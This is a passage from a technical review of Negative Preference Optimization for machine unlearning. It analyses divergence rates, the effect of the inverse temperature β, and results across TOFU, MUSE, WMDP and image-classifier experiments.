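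The limit η ≤ 1 keeps NPO from moving too far before W shrinks. The first NPO step is a full gradient-ascent step. If it lowered an answer's log-likelihood by 50 nats, W would fall to 0.013 only after the step. The growth might still be logarithmic after that, but the constants would depend on the step size.

Using the whole forget set at every step keeps the examples' weights shrinking together. This is unnecessary if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, because an update on one example then leaves the other examples' logits unchanged, and the rates hold for smaller batches as long as training returns to every example regularly. If the inputs are only nearly orthogonal, an example that training has not reached yet keeps a weight near 1 while the other weights shrink, so its first update could partly undo the forgetting of the other examples. The theorem does not cover smaller batches with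 nearly orthogonal inputs, or optimizers such as AdamW.

Leaving out the retain loss keeps every update within the span of the forget inputs. Gradients from retained examples would add other directions and could pull the model back, so gradient ascent might no longer diverge at all. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses whether alternating ascent on forget data and descent on retain data drives a model away from its original minimum. It proves that the model escapes when the interaction between the two sets is strong enough relative to the stabilizing factors, and a matching result shows that this threshold is nearly exact. The criterion does not give the speed of escape, which is the subject of Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

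Finally, logistic regression keeps the inputs fixed. In a neural network, the input to the last layer is an internal representation that training can also change. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter. They are a different group from the one that introduced SimNPO. Their method is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to examples with larger estimated influence on the model.

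They used it to make ResNet-18, an image classifier, forget one class of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Accuracy on test images was 92.84% when they updated only the last layer and 61.62% when they updated all layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class was below 1% in both cases. Most of the damage therefore came from changes to the representations, which the theorem holds fixed. However, the influence estimates were designed for the last layer, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

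### Later analyses of the divergence rate

Fan and colleagues, who introduced SimNPO, used a similar calculation to estimate that NPO forgets longer answers in fewer steps. They treat the average log-probability per token as linear in a single parameter, set the reference probability to about 1, and approximate W by 2e^(βR). If an answer has |y| tokens, its total fall in log-likelihood is then

(1/β) log(1 + 2β|y|²t).

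This solution has the same form as the one in Zhang and colleagues' proof, with c = 2|y|². Late in training, the total drop in an answer's log-probability depends only logarithmically on its length. At β = 0.1, the log-probability of a 100-token answer falls about 32 nats further than that of a 20-token answer.

The approximation is unreliable at the start, where it sets W to 2 instead of 1 and so makes NPO appear twice as fast as gradient ascent. For a one-token answer, it predicts that a 10-nat fall takes 8.6 time units, while the exact solution gives 14. For a 50-nat fall, the error is only about 3% (737 units instead of 762).

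By the same reasoning, the log-probability per token under SimNPO falls by (1/β) log(1 + 2βt), whatever the answer's length. SimNPO therefore diverges logarithmically rather than linearly even without a reference model, because its weight, which depends only on the answer's current probability, also shrinks exponentially as the log-probability falls.

Fan and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the unlearned and original models on Forget05. They describe it as growing logarithmically for both NPO and SimNPO, and much more slowly than for gradient ascent. The shape of the curves is weak evidence of logarithmic growth, because the learning rate fell linearly after the first epoch and would have flattened them anyway. The contrast with gradient ascent is better evidence, since all the methods used that schedule.

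*IMU* contains a divergence theorem of its own for logistic regression. After t updates on single examples, it bounds the squared distance D² by

η²λ²nt² for gradient ascent, and

η²λ²nt² · w² for NPO,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, and w is the largest of NPO's weights. The bound for the paper's own method has the same form, with its influence weights in place of NPO's.

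The NPO bound on D also grows in proportion to t. This is consistent with the logarithmic rate because these are only upper bounds, and a quantity that grows like log t also stays below a multiple of t. To make the analysis tractable, the proof treats each NPO weight as a fixed number. This removes the fading of W, which is the source of the logarithm. With the weights fixed at their starting value of 1, NPO's bound is identical to that of gradient ascent.

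The bounds are also looser than necessary. Each update uses one example, so the accumulated gradients have a total size of at most t, and the factor of n can be dropped.

An earlier version of *IMU* used similar formulas to argue that gradient ascent diverges fastest of the three methods, because the weights in the other two are usually below 1. The argument applied each method's weights to the same accumulated gradients, but each method follows its own path and produces different gradients. The argument therefore does not prove that gradient ascent diverges faster than NPO, although that conclusion agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

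An experiment in that version makes NPO's slow drift look less reassuring. When NPO made an image classifier forget one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class quickly fell to 2.37% and then stabilized, while the model's general accuracy kept declining, from 92.01% to 85.89%. Accuracy near zero has little room to fall, so accuracy on a forgotten class can look stable while the weights continue to move and the rest of the model gets worse.

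## What the inverse temperature β controls

The constant β sets how quickly NPO's updates on an answer shrink as that answer becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. When β is very large, the updates shrink to almost nothing soon after training starts. Published experiments have used values from 0.01 to 10.

The name comes from physics, where β is one divided by the temperature, so Zhang and colleagues call β → 0 the high-temperature limit. Some papers call β itself the temperature, which is also reasonable because β divides the reward in DPO's formula for the best model, exp(r/β), as a temperature would. A "high temperature" can therefore mean a small β in one paper and a large β in another.

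### As β approaches zero

Proposition 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper states that, for any fixed weights θ,

lim_{β→0} [L_NPO(θ) − (2/β) ln 2] = L_GA(θ) − E[log π_ref(y|x)],

and that the gradient of L_NPO tends to the gradient of L_GA. The subtracted term, (2/β) ln 2, is the value of the NPO loss at the start of unlearning, which grows without limit as β shrinks. The last term does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on training.

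A short proof uses the identity

log(1 + e^z) = ln 2 + z/2 + log cosh(z/2),

where cosh(s) = (e^s + e^(−s))/2. Setting z = βR and multiplying by 2/β gives the NPO loss for one example:

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)) = (2/β) ln 2 + R + (2/β) log cosh(βR/2).

For small s, log cosh(s) is close to s²/2, so the last term is close to βR²/4 and vanishes as β goes to zero. Subtracting (2/β) ln 2 then leaves only R. The average of R over the forget set is L_GA minus the average of log π_ref, which proves the first claim. Zhang and colleagues reach the same result by expanding the exponential.

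The gradients need a separate argument, because two functions can be close in value and still have different slopes. As β tends to 0, the gradient weight W = 2σ(βR) tends to 2σ(0) = 1 for every example, so the NPO gradient tends to the gradient-ascent gradient.

The identity also shows that NPO is gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing an answer's log-likelihood. While βR is near zero, the penalty is about (β/4)R², so β sets its strength. Once R is very negative, the penalty grows almost as fast as R falls, so it nearly cancels the gradient ascent term. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, β weighted the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. In NPO it still discourages movement away from that model, but only on the answers being forgotten.

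Proposition 1 holds θ fixed while β shrinks, but in training β is fixed and R keeps falling, so W eventually approaches zero however small β is. W stays above 0.9 until the answer's log-probability has fallen by about 0.2/β nats, or 20 nats at β = 0.01.

### As β becomes large

For large s, log cosh(s) is close to |s| − ln 2. As β grows, the penalty therefore tends to |R|, the constant (2/β) ln 2 tends to zero, and the loss on one example tends to

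R + |R| = 2 max(R, 0).

The NPO loss differs from this limit by at most (2/β) ln 2, which is 1.39 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 10. In the limit, W is 2 for an answer that has become more likely since unlearning began and 0 for one that has become less likely.

Such a loss does little to make the model forget and mainly keeps the answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start. At any finite β, the first step is still a full gradient-ascent step, so the amount of forgetting depends mostly on the size of that step. If that step lowers an answer's log-likelihood by 3 nats, W at β = 10 falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If updates from a retain loss later make the answer more likely again, NPO counteracts them only when the answer has nearly returned to its original likelihood.

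*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes β as controlling the "smoothness" of NPO's reweighting. The weight W declines gradually when β is small and abruptly when β is large.

### Between the two limits

W reaches one half at R = −(ln 3)/β, so the fall in log-likelihood that halves the push is inversely proportional to β.

| β | R at which W = 0.5 | R at which W = 0.1 | Share of its probability a token keeps when W = 0.5, 20-token answer |
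|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −110 | −294 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | −11 | −29 | 58% |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −5.9 | 90% |
| 1 | −1.1 | −2.9 | 95% |

The last column divides the fall in the answer's log-probability evenly among its tokens. At β = 1, the gradient weight has halved by the time the average token has lost only 5% of its probability, which would rarely change what the model writes. At β = 0.01, the average token is more than 200 times less likely when the weight has halved.

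### How β changes the drift

The one-example model from the divergence proof shows how β affects the rest of a run. If u is the fall in log-likelihood, t the training time and g the length of the gradient, multiplying its solution by β gives

βu + e^(βu) − 1 = 2βg²t.

Apart from g, this equation contains only the products βu and βt. Every β therefore produces the same curve, stretched by 1/β along both axes. For example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 gives a curve that takes ten times as long to fall ten times as far.

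The table gives the fall in nats for g = 1.

| Training time | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 29 | 44 | 79 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 53 | 91 | 290 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 76 | 138 | 528 | 10,000 |

Late in training, u is close to (1/β) log(2βg²t), so halving β roughly doubles the drift. More exactly, it doubles the drift and subtracts (2/β) ln 2, where β is the value before halving. For example, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 increases a drift of 76 nats to 2 × 76 − 14 = 138 nats. Zhang and colleagues' bounds for logistic regression support this scaling but don't determine the exact ratio, because their constants also depend on β.

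β also determines how evenly the model forgets. In the earlier example of two answers, one with a gradient twice as long as the other's, the faster answer's lead under NPO approaches (ln 4)/β late in training. That is 1.4 nats at β = 1, 14 at β = 0.1 and 139 at β = 0.01.

### Forgetting too little or behaving like ascent

In the earlier example, the log-probability of the memorized answer had to fall by 58 nats to match the retrained model. In the one-example model, gradient ascent takes 58 time units to do this. NPO takes 68 at β = 0.01, about 1,700 at β = 0.1, and about four trillion at β = 0.5. With a large β, training would end long before the model had forgotten the answer.

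With a small β, the answer's log-probability falls quickly, but it is again hard to stop at the right time. At β = 0.01, the model is within 10 nats of its target from time 55 to time 83, so training for 50% too long overshoots by more than 10 nats. Relative to training time, that window is nearly as narrow as gradient ascent's and far narrower than the one at β = 0.1.

A good β therefore depends on how much log-probability an answer has to lose, which can vary widely within a forget set. For W to reach 0.1 just as an answer hits its target, β must be about 0.05 if the answer has to lose 58 nats and about 0.6 if it has to lose 5. If both answers have gradients of the same length, a run at β = 0.05 that lowers the first by 58 nats also lowers the second by 58, which is 53 more than it needed.

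### Trade-off curves in a small classifier

Zhang and colleagues varied β in their small classification experiment. They drew 200 forget inputs and 1,000 retain inputs with 16 coordinates each, and made label 1 more common in the forget set and label 0 more common in the retain set. They then measured the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models on each set, where zero on both would mean perfect unlearning.

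Each run of gradient ascent, and of NPO at several values of β, was plotted as a curve with divergence on the forget set on one axis and divergence on the retain set on the other. All the curves started at 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. As β decreased, the NPO curves approached the gradient-ascent curve, as Proposition 1 predicts.

Because the plot leaves out time, every run would trace the same curve if β changed only the speed of unlearning, as happens with a single forget example and very small steps. The curves differed, so β also changed the path the model took, probably because W weights examples differently. With β tuned, NPO did less damage on the retain set than gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting, even though neither method used a retain loss.

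Zhang and colleagues tuned β to high values, choosing 1 when the forget and retain inputs came from separate regions and 10 when both came from the same distribution. A two-label task requires much smaller changes in log-likelihood than a text task. For example, lowering a label's probability from 0.73 to 0.27 reduces its log-likelihood by 1 nat. When the two sets share a distribution, the original and retrained models probably disagree less, which would favor the larger β.

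The learning rates changed as well. NPO used 0.005 with β = 1 and 0.05 with β = 10. Gradient ascent used 0.0005 and 0.0001 in the corresponding comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues needed it to stay stable for 2,000 steps. Before W shrank them, NPO's steps were 10 and 500 times as large as gradient ascent's. With a large β, the model forgets little unless the learning rate is also large, so the two have to be tuned together.

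### The G-effect

Wang and colleagues studied β in a language model with the gradient dot product mentioned earlier, which they call the gradient effect, or G-effect. Let L_u be the unlearning loss and L_D the prediction loss on some dataset D. The G-effect at a given training step is

e = ∇L_D(θ) · ∇L_u(θ).

A gradient step of size η changes the weights by −η∇L_u, which changes L_D by approximately −ηe. A step with a negative G-effect therefore makes the model worse at predicting D, which is the goal if D is the forget set but harmful if it is the retain set. An ideal unlearning loss would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or more on the retain set.

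NPO's G-effect is the average, over the forget examples, of each example's gradient-ascent G-effect multiplied by its weight W. W scales an example's forgetting and harm equally, so lowering W does not improve the ratio between them. β can improve the overall ratio only by changing which examples dominate the update, or by ending the run before the steps where harm outweighs forgetting.

Wang and colleagues calculated the G-effect through about 60 steps on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B. Under gradient ascent, it reached about −350,000 on the forget set. Its magnitude was much smaller under NPO, and a larger β reduced it further and returned it to near zero sooner. At β = 1 or 2, NPO's effect was mostly over by step 15. As β decreased, the effects on the forget and retain sets grew and became more alike, as they are under gradient ascent.

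They conclude that at β = 1 and 2 the forgetting outweighed the harm to retained knowledge, but the sentence stating this contradicts itself because it describes the effect on the retain set as the larger of the two. The G-effect on the retain set was negative overall for every forget loss they examined, so no β made NPO harmless without additional protection for retained knowledge.

The output layer's G-effect also stayed large under gradient ascent but was negligible under NPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent was scaling up this layer's outputs, which kept lowering a loss that has no lower bound.

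β also affected how well the weights picked out examples that the model could forget at little cost. With a larger β, the high-weight and low-weight examples differed more clearly in how much harm they did. As β approaches zero all the weights approach 1, so they cannot distinguish examples at all.

Even so, a larger β did not fix the mismatches described earlier. At β = 2, some of the most harmful examples had weights of 0.6 to 0.8. These mismatches were more common at step 5 than at steps 10 and 15, and the pattern changed noticeably from one checkpoint to the next.

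The G-effect is a first-order approximation for plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, so the size of the G-effect at a given step only roughly indicates how much the model changed.

### A sweep from 0.05 to 10

Wang and colleagues also compared ten values of β on TOFU, using a KL penalty to protect retained knowledge. A more aggressive setting makes a model forget more but also does more damage to its performance on other data. They therefore averaged each unlearned model's weights with the original model's, adjusting the mixture to bring performance on other data back to a similar level, and then compared how much each model still remembered.

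The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten answers for Llama-2-7B at seven of the ten values. Lower is better.

| β | Forget01 | Forget05 | Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

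A small β worked best on Forget01, where the model had only two authors to forget. On Forget05, varying β over a 200-fold range made little difference, and on Forget10 the largest values did slightly better. The smaller model Phi-1.5 instead did worse with a large β on Forget10. Its extraction strength was 0.48 before unlearning, 0.44 after unlearning with β = 0.05, and 0.55 with β = 10. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.5 in all their main comparisons, although it was not clearly the best value in the sweep.

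The weak effect makes sense if β mostly determines how far training moves a model along a similar path. Mixing each model's weights with the original ones brings every model to about the same level of damage, which removes most of that difference. The matching was only approximate, with extraction strength on retained answers ranging from 0.70 to 0.79, so small gaps in the table mean little.

The results at large β also show a limit of the one-example model. At β = 10, W is below 0.0001 once an answer's log-probability has fallen by one nat, yet extraction strength on Forget05 still fell from 0.77 to 0.57 after the mixing. The first steps may have been large enough to overshoot, and AdamW may have kept later steps large even when the gradients were small.

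### Values in use

The β that experimenters choose varies a good deal with the task.

| Task | β | Fall in log-likelihood that halves W |
|---|---|---|
| Two-label classification | 1 or 10 | 1.1 or 0.11 nats |
| TOFU, Wang and colleagues | 0.5 | 2.2 nats |
| MUSE, news and books | 0.1 | 11 nats |
| WMDP, biosecurity texts | 0.01 to 0.05 | 22 to 110 nats |

Zhang and colleagues give β = 0.1 for DPO and KTO on TOFU, calling it "commonly recognized as the optimal inverse temperature in most cases", but their paper gives no value for NPO. That recommendation comes from preference training, where β multiplies the difference between two log-ratios. In NPO, β multiplies the change in a single answer's log-likelihood, so a value that works for DPO may not work for NPO.

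The last two rows come from Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), who tested whether brief fine-tuning could restore forgotten knowledge in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and its forget set is plain text instead of short answers. The paper does not explain the small β, but long texts are a plausible reason. If a 500-token passage loses 0.1 nats per token, its log-likelihood falls by 50 nats. W is then 0.01 at β = 0.1, but 0.76 at β = 0.01.

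With β this small, NPO should resemble gradient ascent, and at first it did. After 125 steps with a retain loss, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered 26% of the biosecurity questions correctly under NPO and 27% under gradient ascent, where chance is 25%. General knowledge scores were also close, at 44% and 43%. But the two methods had not produced equivalent models, since fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 43% for NPO and 55% for gradient ascent.

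### Summed and averaged log-likelihoods

The effect of a given β depends on whether the log-likelihood is summed or averaged over an answer's tokens. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. both define NPO with the sum, while some related losses, such as SimNPO, use the average.

Let |y| be the number of tokens. If a program replaces R with R/|y| and keeps the rest of the loss, the gradient weight becomes 2σ(βR/|y|). For this weight to match that of the summed version, β has to be |y| times as large. A β of 0.1 with the summed R corresponds to a β of 2 with the averaged R for a 20-token answer, 10 for a 100-token answer and about 205 for a 2,048-token passage.

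Keeping β = 0.1 while switching from summed to averaged token log-probabilities therefore changes the method drastically. W now halves only when the average token's log-probability has fallen by 11 nats, which makes the token 59,000 times less likely. Until then, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length.

The useful range of β is higher for Wang and colleagues' token-level version of NPO, because a single token's log-ratio is usually far smaller than the sum for a whole answer. They chose β = 4 for Forget01 and Forget05 and β = 5 for Forget10, about ten times their value for ordinary NPO. In the same kind of sweep on Forget05, the token-level version's extraction strength was 0.57 at β = 0.05, 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 10, so a large β helped greatly, whereas it had made little difference to ordinary NPO.

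Multiplying a summed β by a typical answer length roughly converts it to an averaged β. The conversion cannot be exact when answers in the forget set differ in length. At an averaged β of 5, a 20-token answer gets the weight it would have at a summed β of 0.25, and a 100-token answer the weight it would have at 0.05.

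## Experiments on whether collapse is avoided

In most published tests, the model stayed usable after NPO but not after plain gradient ascent. It is harder to tell how much the loss itself contributed, because nearly all of these runs also trained on the retain set. Later comparisons also differ on how good NPO is, partly because they measure different things.

### The 2024 experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested the methods on the small two-label classifier on which they also varied β. By step 1,200 of 2,000, gradient ascent, NPO and DPO had all come close to the retrained model on the forget set, with a KL divergence below 0.005. On the retain set, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained model even with a retain loss, while the divergence of NPO with a retain loss (NPO+RT) levelled off.

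DPO with a retain loss also levelled off, even though its preferred labels were chosen at random. DPO and NPO both use the logistic function, which reduces the gradient weight on examples as they are forgotten. This reduction probably explains the stability in this test, and leaving out the preferred answer was not necessary to achieve it. NPO+RT still had the best trade-off, since it stayed closest to the retrained model on the retain set for a given amount of forgetting.

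Zhang and colleagues ran ten epochs of unlearning on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, using five random seeds. They compared NPO with variants of gradient ascent, DPO and KTO, and with training on "I don't know" answers. On Forget01, some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. On Forget05, only NPO variants passed, and on Forget10, only NPO+RT passed while keeping most of the model's utility. NPO+RT's wrong answers were fluent and followed the same templates as the true ones.

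Part of this pattern comes from the statistical test, which is much easier to pass with few questions. With the 40 questions of Forget01, a model passes if the largest gap between its curve and the retrained model's is below about 0.30. The limit is about 0.14 for the 200 questions of Forget05 and about 0.11 for the 300 that Zhang and colleagues sampled from larger sets.

The experiments compared the methods at the epoch where each had its best forget quality. This choice favours gradient ascent, whose forget quality peaked only briefly. NPO's forget quality rose for several epochs and then levelled off, so the exact stopping point mattered much less.

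The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the forget set, also rose sharply under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. Zhang and colleagues argue that a moderate, stable value is preferable because the model then still writes fluent sentences, but with the wrong content. Some earlier unlearning methods had instead tried to maximize the divergence.

### How much the retain loss contributes

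On Forget10, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5 while keeping the weight on NPO at 1. Model utility rose steadily as the retain weight increased. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, but was lower at 5.

The rise in forget quality surprised the researchers, since the retain loss doesn't train the model to forget anything. But forget quality is also low when a model has lost too much. If the retain loss preserves sentence templates, as the researchers suspect, it raises forget quality by repairing damage unrelated to the forgotten facts. Forget quality later falls because NPO's share of the total weight shrinks. Under AdamW only the ratio of the weights matters, and at a retain weight of 5, NPO has one sixth of the total.

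NPO without a retain loss therefore damaged the model enough on Forget10 to lower forget quality. Zhang and colleagues also note that the retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. In these runs, good results on the larger tasks required both the NPO loss and a retain loss, since gradient ascent with a retain loss still failed on Forget05 and Forget10.

The dependence is clearest on even larger forget sets. Only NPO+RT passed the threshold when the task was to forget 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 10⁻³, a largest gap of about 0.16 where 0.11 would pass. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 achieved the same on Forget90.

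Forget90 leaves only 20 authors, or 400 questions, in the retain set. With a retain-loss weight of 12, unlearning is largely ordinary fine-tuning on those 400 questions, the same questions the retrained model learned from. Success on Forget90 shows that NPO works alongside a strong retain loss, but it is weak evidence that the NPO loss prevents collapse on its own. Zhang and colleagues tuned the weight for NPO+RT, so these runs don't show whether gradient ascent would also have avoided collapse with such a heavy retain loss.

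### Forget05 again

Fan and colleagues repeated the Forget05 test with the same model in the paper that introduced SimNPO. Their results, averaged over five trials, separate the effect of NPO from that of the retain loss better than a comparison with plain gradient ascent. Overlap, measured by the ROUGE-L score, is the share of the reference answer that the model's answer reproduces.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of retained answers | Overlap, retained answers | Overlap, real authors |
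|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO + retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Plain gradient ascent collapsed completely. With a retain loss, gradient ascent had almost the same final utility as NPO, and the two did similar damage to answers about the retained invented authors. But NPO came far closer to the retrained model on the forget set, and it preserved answers about real authors, where gradient ascent lost more than a third of the overlap.

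Model utility understates how much NPO damaged the retained answers. Their probability fell from 0.99 to 0.51, but utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. Some of the other components of utility improved, such as the probability score on questions about real authors, which rose from 0.44 to 0.50. As in the *TULIP* example, such a rise cannot reflect new knowledge.

TOFU adjusts these probabilities for length, so 0.51 is roughly the probability per token. For a 20-token answer, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 per token lowers the probability of the whole answer from 0.82 to about one in 700,000, a drop of 13 nats in log-probability. With β = 0.1 and a retain weight of 1, the lower bound on the combined loss allows a drop of up to 13.9 nats, so it does not rule out damage on this scale.

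NPO also seems to have made the forgotten answers less likely than they are in the retrained model, which is the target. The column that gives their probabilities is labelled as one minus the probability, but it appears to contain the probability itself for the unlearned models. If so, their probability per token was 0.06 after NPO, compared with 0.15 in the retrained model. Forget quality could still be high because the truth ratio compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so it stays the same if both fall by the same factor.

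The difference between NPO's 0.79 and SimNPO's 0.99 is smaller than it looks. With 200 questions, these values correspond to maximum gaps between the curves of about 0.065 and 0.045, a difference of four questions.

In some of the sample answers that Fan and colleagues printed, the NPO model repeated the same text. Repetition does not reveal the forgotten facts, but the retrained model does not answer that way, and a user could tell that the NPO model had been altered. A mild form of collapse can therefore persist on the forgotten questions even when the average scores are good.

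NPO did much worse on nominally the same test in the runs described earlier from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* and from Wang and colleagues. Such studies differ in the retain term, its weight, β and the stopping point, and NPO's scores evidently depend on these choices.

### MUSE

TOFU's short invented answers are a narrow test. MUSE, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses longer real texts. Its News part contains news articles and its Books part contains copyrighted books. The experimenter fine-tunes one model on a forget set and a retain set together, and another on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained model. The main scores are:

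- verbatim memorization (VerbMem), the overlap between the model's continuation of a forgotten passage and the real one;
- knowledge memorization (KnowMem), the overlap between its answers to questions about the texts and the correct answers, computed separately for forgotten and retained texts;
- privacy leakage (PrivLeak), which compares how well an attack can detect that the forgotten texts were in the training data with how well it does on the retrained model.

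Privacy leakage should be zero. A large negative value means that the model still assigns unusually high probability to the forgotten texts. A large positive value means that it assigns them unusually low probability, which also reveals that they were in the training data.

Two groups tested NPO with a retain loss on MUSE, both using Llama-2-7B for News and ICLM-7B for Books. The table shows their News results. The first two rows come from Fan and colleagues, and the corresponding values in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* are within about two points of theirs.

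| Model | VerbMem, forgotten | KnowMem, forgotten | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| NPO, Fan and colleagues | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| NPO, *Attention Smoothing* | 33.7 | 54.3 | −86.0 | 50.5 |

In Fan and colleagues' run, NPO cut verbatim memorization almost to zero, far below the retrained model's level, and lost almost a third of the retained knowledge. In the other run, the model kept most of the retained knowledge but still recalled too much of the text it was meant to forget. The runs differed even more on Books, where retained knowledge fell from 67.0 to 23.7 in Fan and colleagues' run but only from 69.1 to 61.4 in the other, which left verbatim memorization at 53.2.

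The same method can therefore forget too much or too little on the same data. Differences in tuning are the likely cause, but the code may differ too. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that the existing implementations of NPO for TOFU and MUSE use different formulations. The ranking of NPO and SimNPO also changes between studies. SimNPO retained more knowledge than NPO in its creators' tests, but it did worse than NPO on all four News scores in the second study's runs with an ordinary retain loss.

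In both studies, NPO failed to remove much of what the model had learned from the News articles it was meant to forget. The model could still answer most questions about them, scoring 54 to 57 compared with 33 for the retrained model, even though NPO had lowered the probability of particular passages.

Both studies also found that NPO did less damage than gradient ascent. On Books, gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced the retained-knowledge score to 0.1 in one study and 0.0 in the other. Even NPO's score of 23.7 avoids collapse by that standard, but the model still lost two thirds of its score on the retained books.

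### Damage that continues after forgetting levels off

Image classifiers offer a cleaner test of NPO itself because NPO is often run on them without retain data. *IMU* tested NPO and gradient ascent on a ResNet-18 classifier that had to forget one CIFAR-10 class at a time. Averaged over the ten classes, accuracy on ordinary test images was 94.4% before unlearning, 85.8% after NPO and 72.4% after gradient ascent. When the task was to forget one narrow category in CIFAR-100, which has finer categories, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.8% with NPO and to 40.9% with gradient ascent.

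The difference was even larger in a test of recognizing the same pedestrian across several cameras. After the model was trained to forget one person, its average precision on people outside its training data fell from 68.5 to 41.4 with NPO and to 4.1 with gradient ascent. So without retained examples, NPO avoided the near-total loss seen with gradient ascent but still did serious damage.

In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, general accuracy kept falling after accuracy on the forgotten class had levelled off. NPO can therefore still need early stopping, but a user who tracked only the forgotten class would see no reason to stop. The size of this effect does not reliably indicate how large it would be in language models, because a ten-class classifier differs greatly from a text generator and most language model runs include a retain loss.

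### Slow forgetting

Slowing the updates can also make unlearning take impractically long. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied how to choose a subset of the forget set that does less damage, and tested this with gradient ascent, NPO and training on refusals. They made Llama-3.1-8B forget one topic at a time from Counterfact, a collection of factual prompts such as "The official language of Caslano is". Every answer was a single token, every method also trained on a retain set, and training changed only small matrices added to one layer.

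Patil and colleagues plotted model utility against the amount of forgetting across epochs for each method and measured the area under the curve. With the full forget set, the area was 0.199 for NPO, 0.343 for gradient ascent and 0.366 for refusal training. They attribute NPO's low area to its very slow training, since it took many more epochs to forget. A curve that ends early encloses little area even if the model is unharmed.

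Speed may not be the whole explanation. They also ran each method on a random 90% of the forget set and checked the other 10%, where NPO's overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.21. If NPO forgot the 90% at least as well as the other 10%, its curve covered about 80% of the forgetting axis. Its area for questions about real authors was 0.308 in that setting, so the average overlap along the curve was about 0.39. The same calculation gives about 0.93 for gradient ascent. Unless the two measurements come from different checkpoints, NPO damaged these unrelated answers much more than gradient ascent did.

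NPO's gradient weight is also an unlikely cause of the slow training if β was 0.1. Cutting the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers its log-probability by 2.3 nats and leaves the weight W at 0.89, so NPO should be nearly as fast as gradient ascent. A larger β or a smaller learning rate would explain the slowness better. The adapters also differed, with rank 4 for NPO and rank 1 for gradient ascent. The experiment therefore shows that NPO can be both slow and harmful in a particular setup, but it doesn't show that the NPO loss necessarily causes either problem.

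### An equal tuning budget

Most of these comparisons come from people proposing a rival to NPO, who have more reason to tune their own method than to tune NPO. Dorna and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each of eight methods 27 tuning trials, using Llama-3.2-1B on Forget10. For NPO, they tried three learning rates, retain weights of 1, 2 and 5, and β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

They scored each model from 0 to 1 in three areas. The forgetting score is high when the model shows little knowledge of the forgotten answers on four measures, including extraction strength. The privacy score is high when four attacks that try to identify training examples give the same results as on the retrained model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to the forgotten questions, relative to the original model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three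 scores.

The table includes RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set toward a random direction.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
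| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

NPO did not collapse here. It kept 99% of the original utility, including fluent answers to the forgotten questions. Its overall score was low because it did poorly on privacy. It forgot more than the retrained model, and the attacks could detect the difference.

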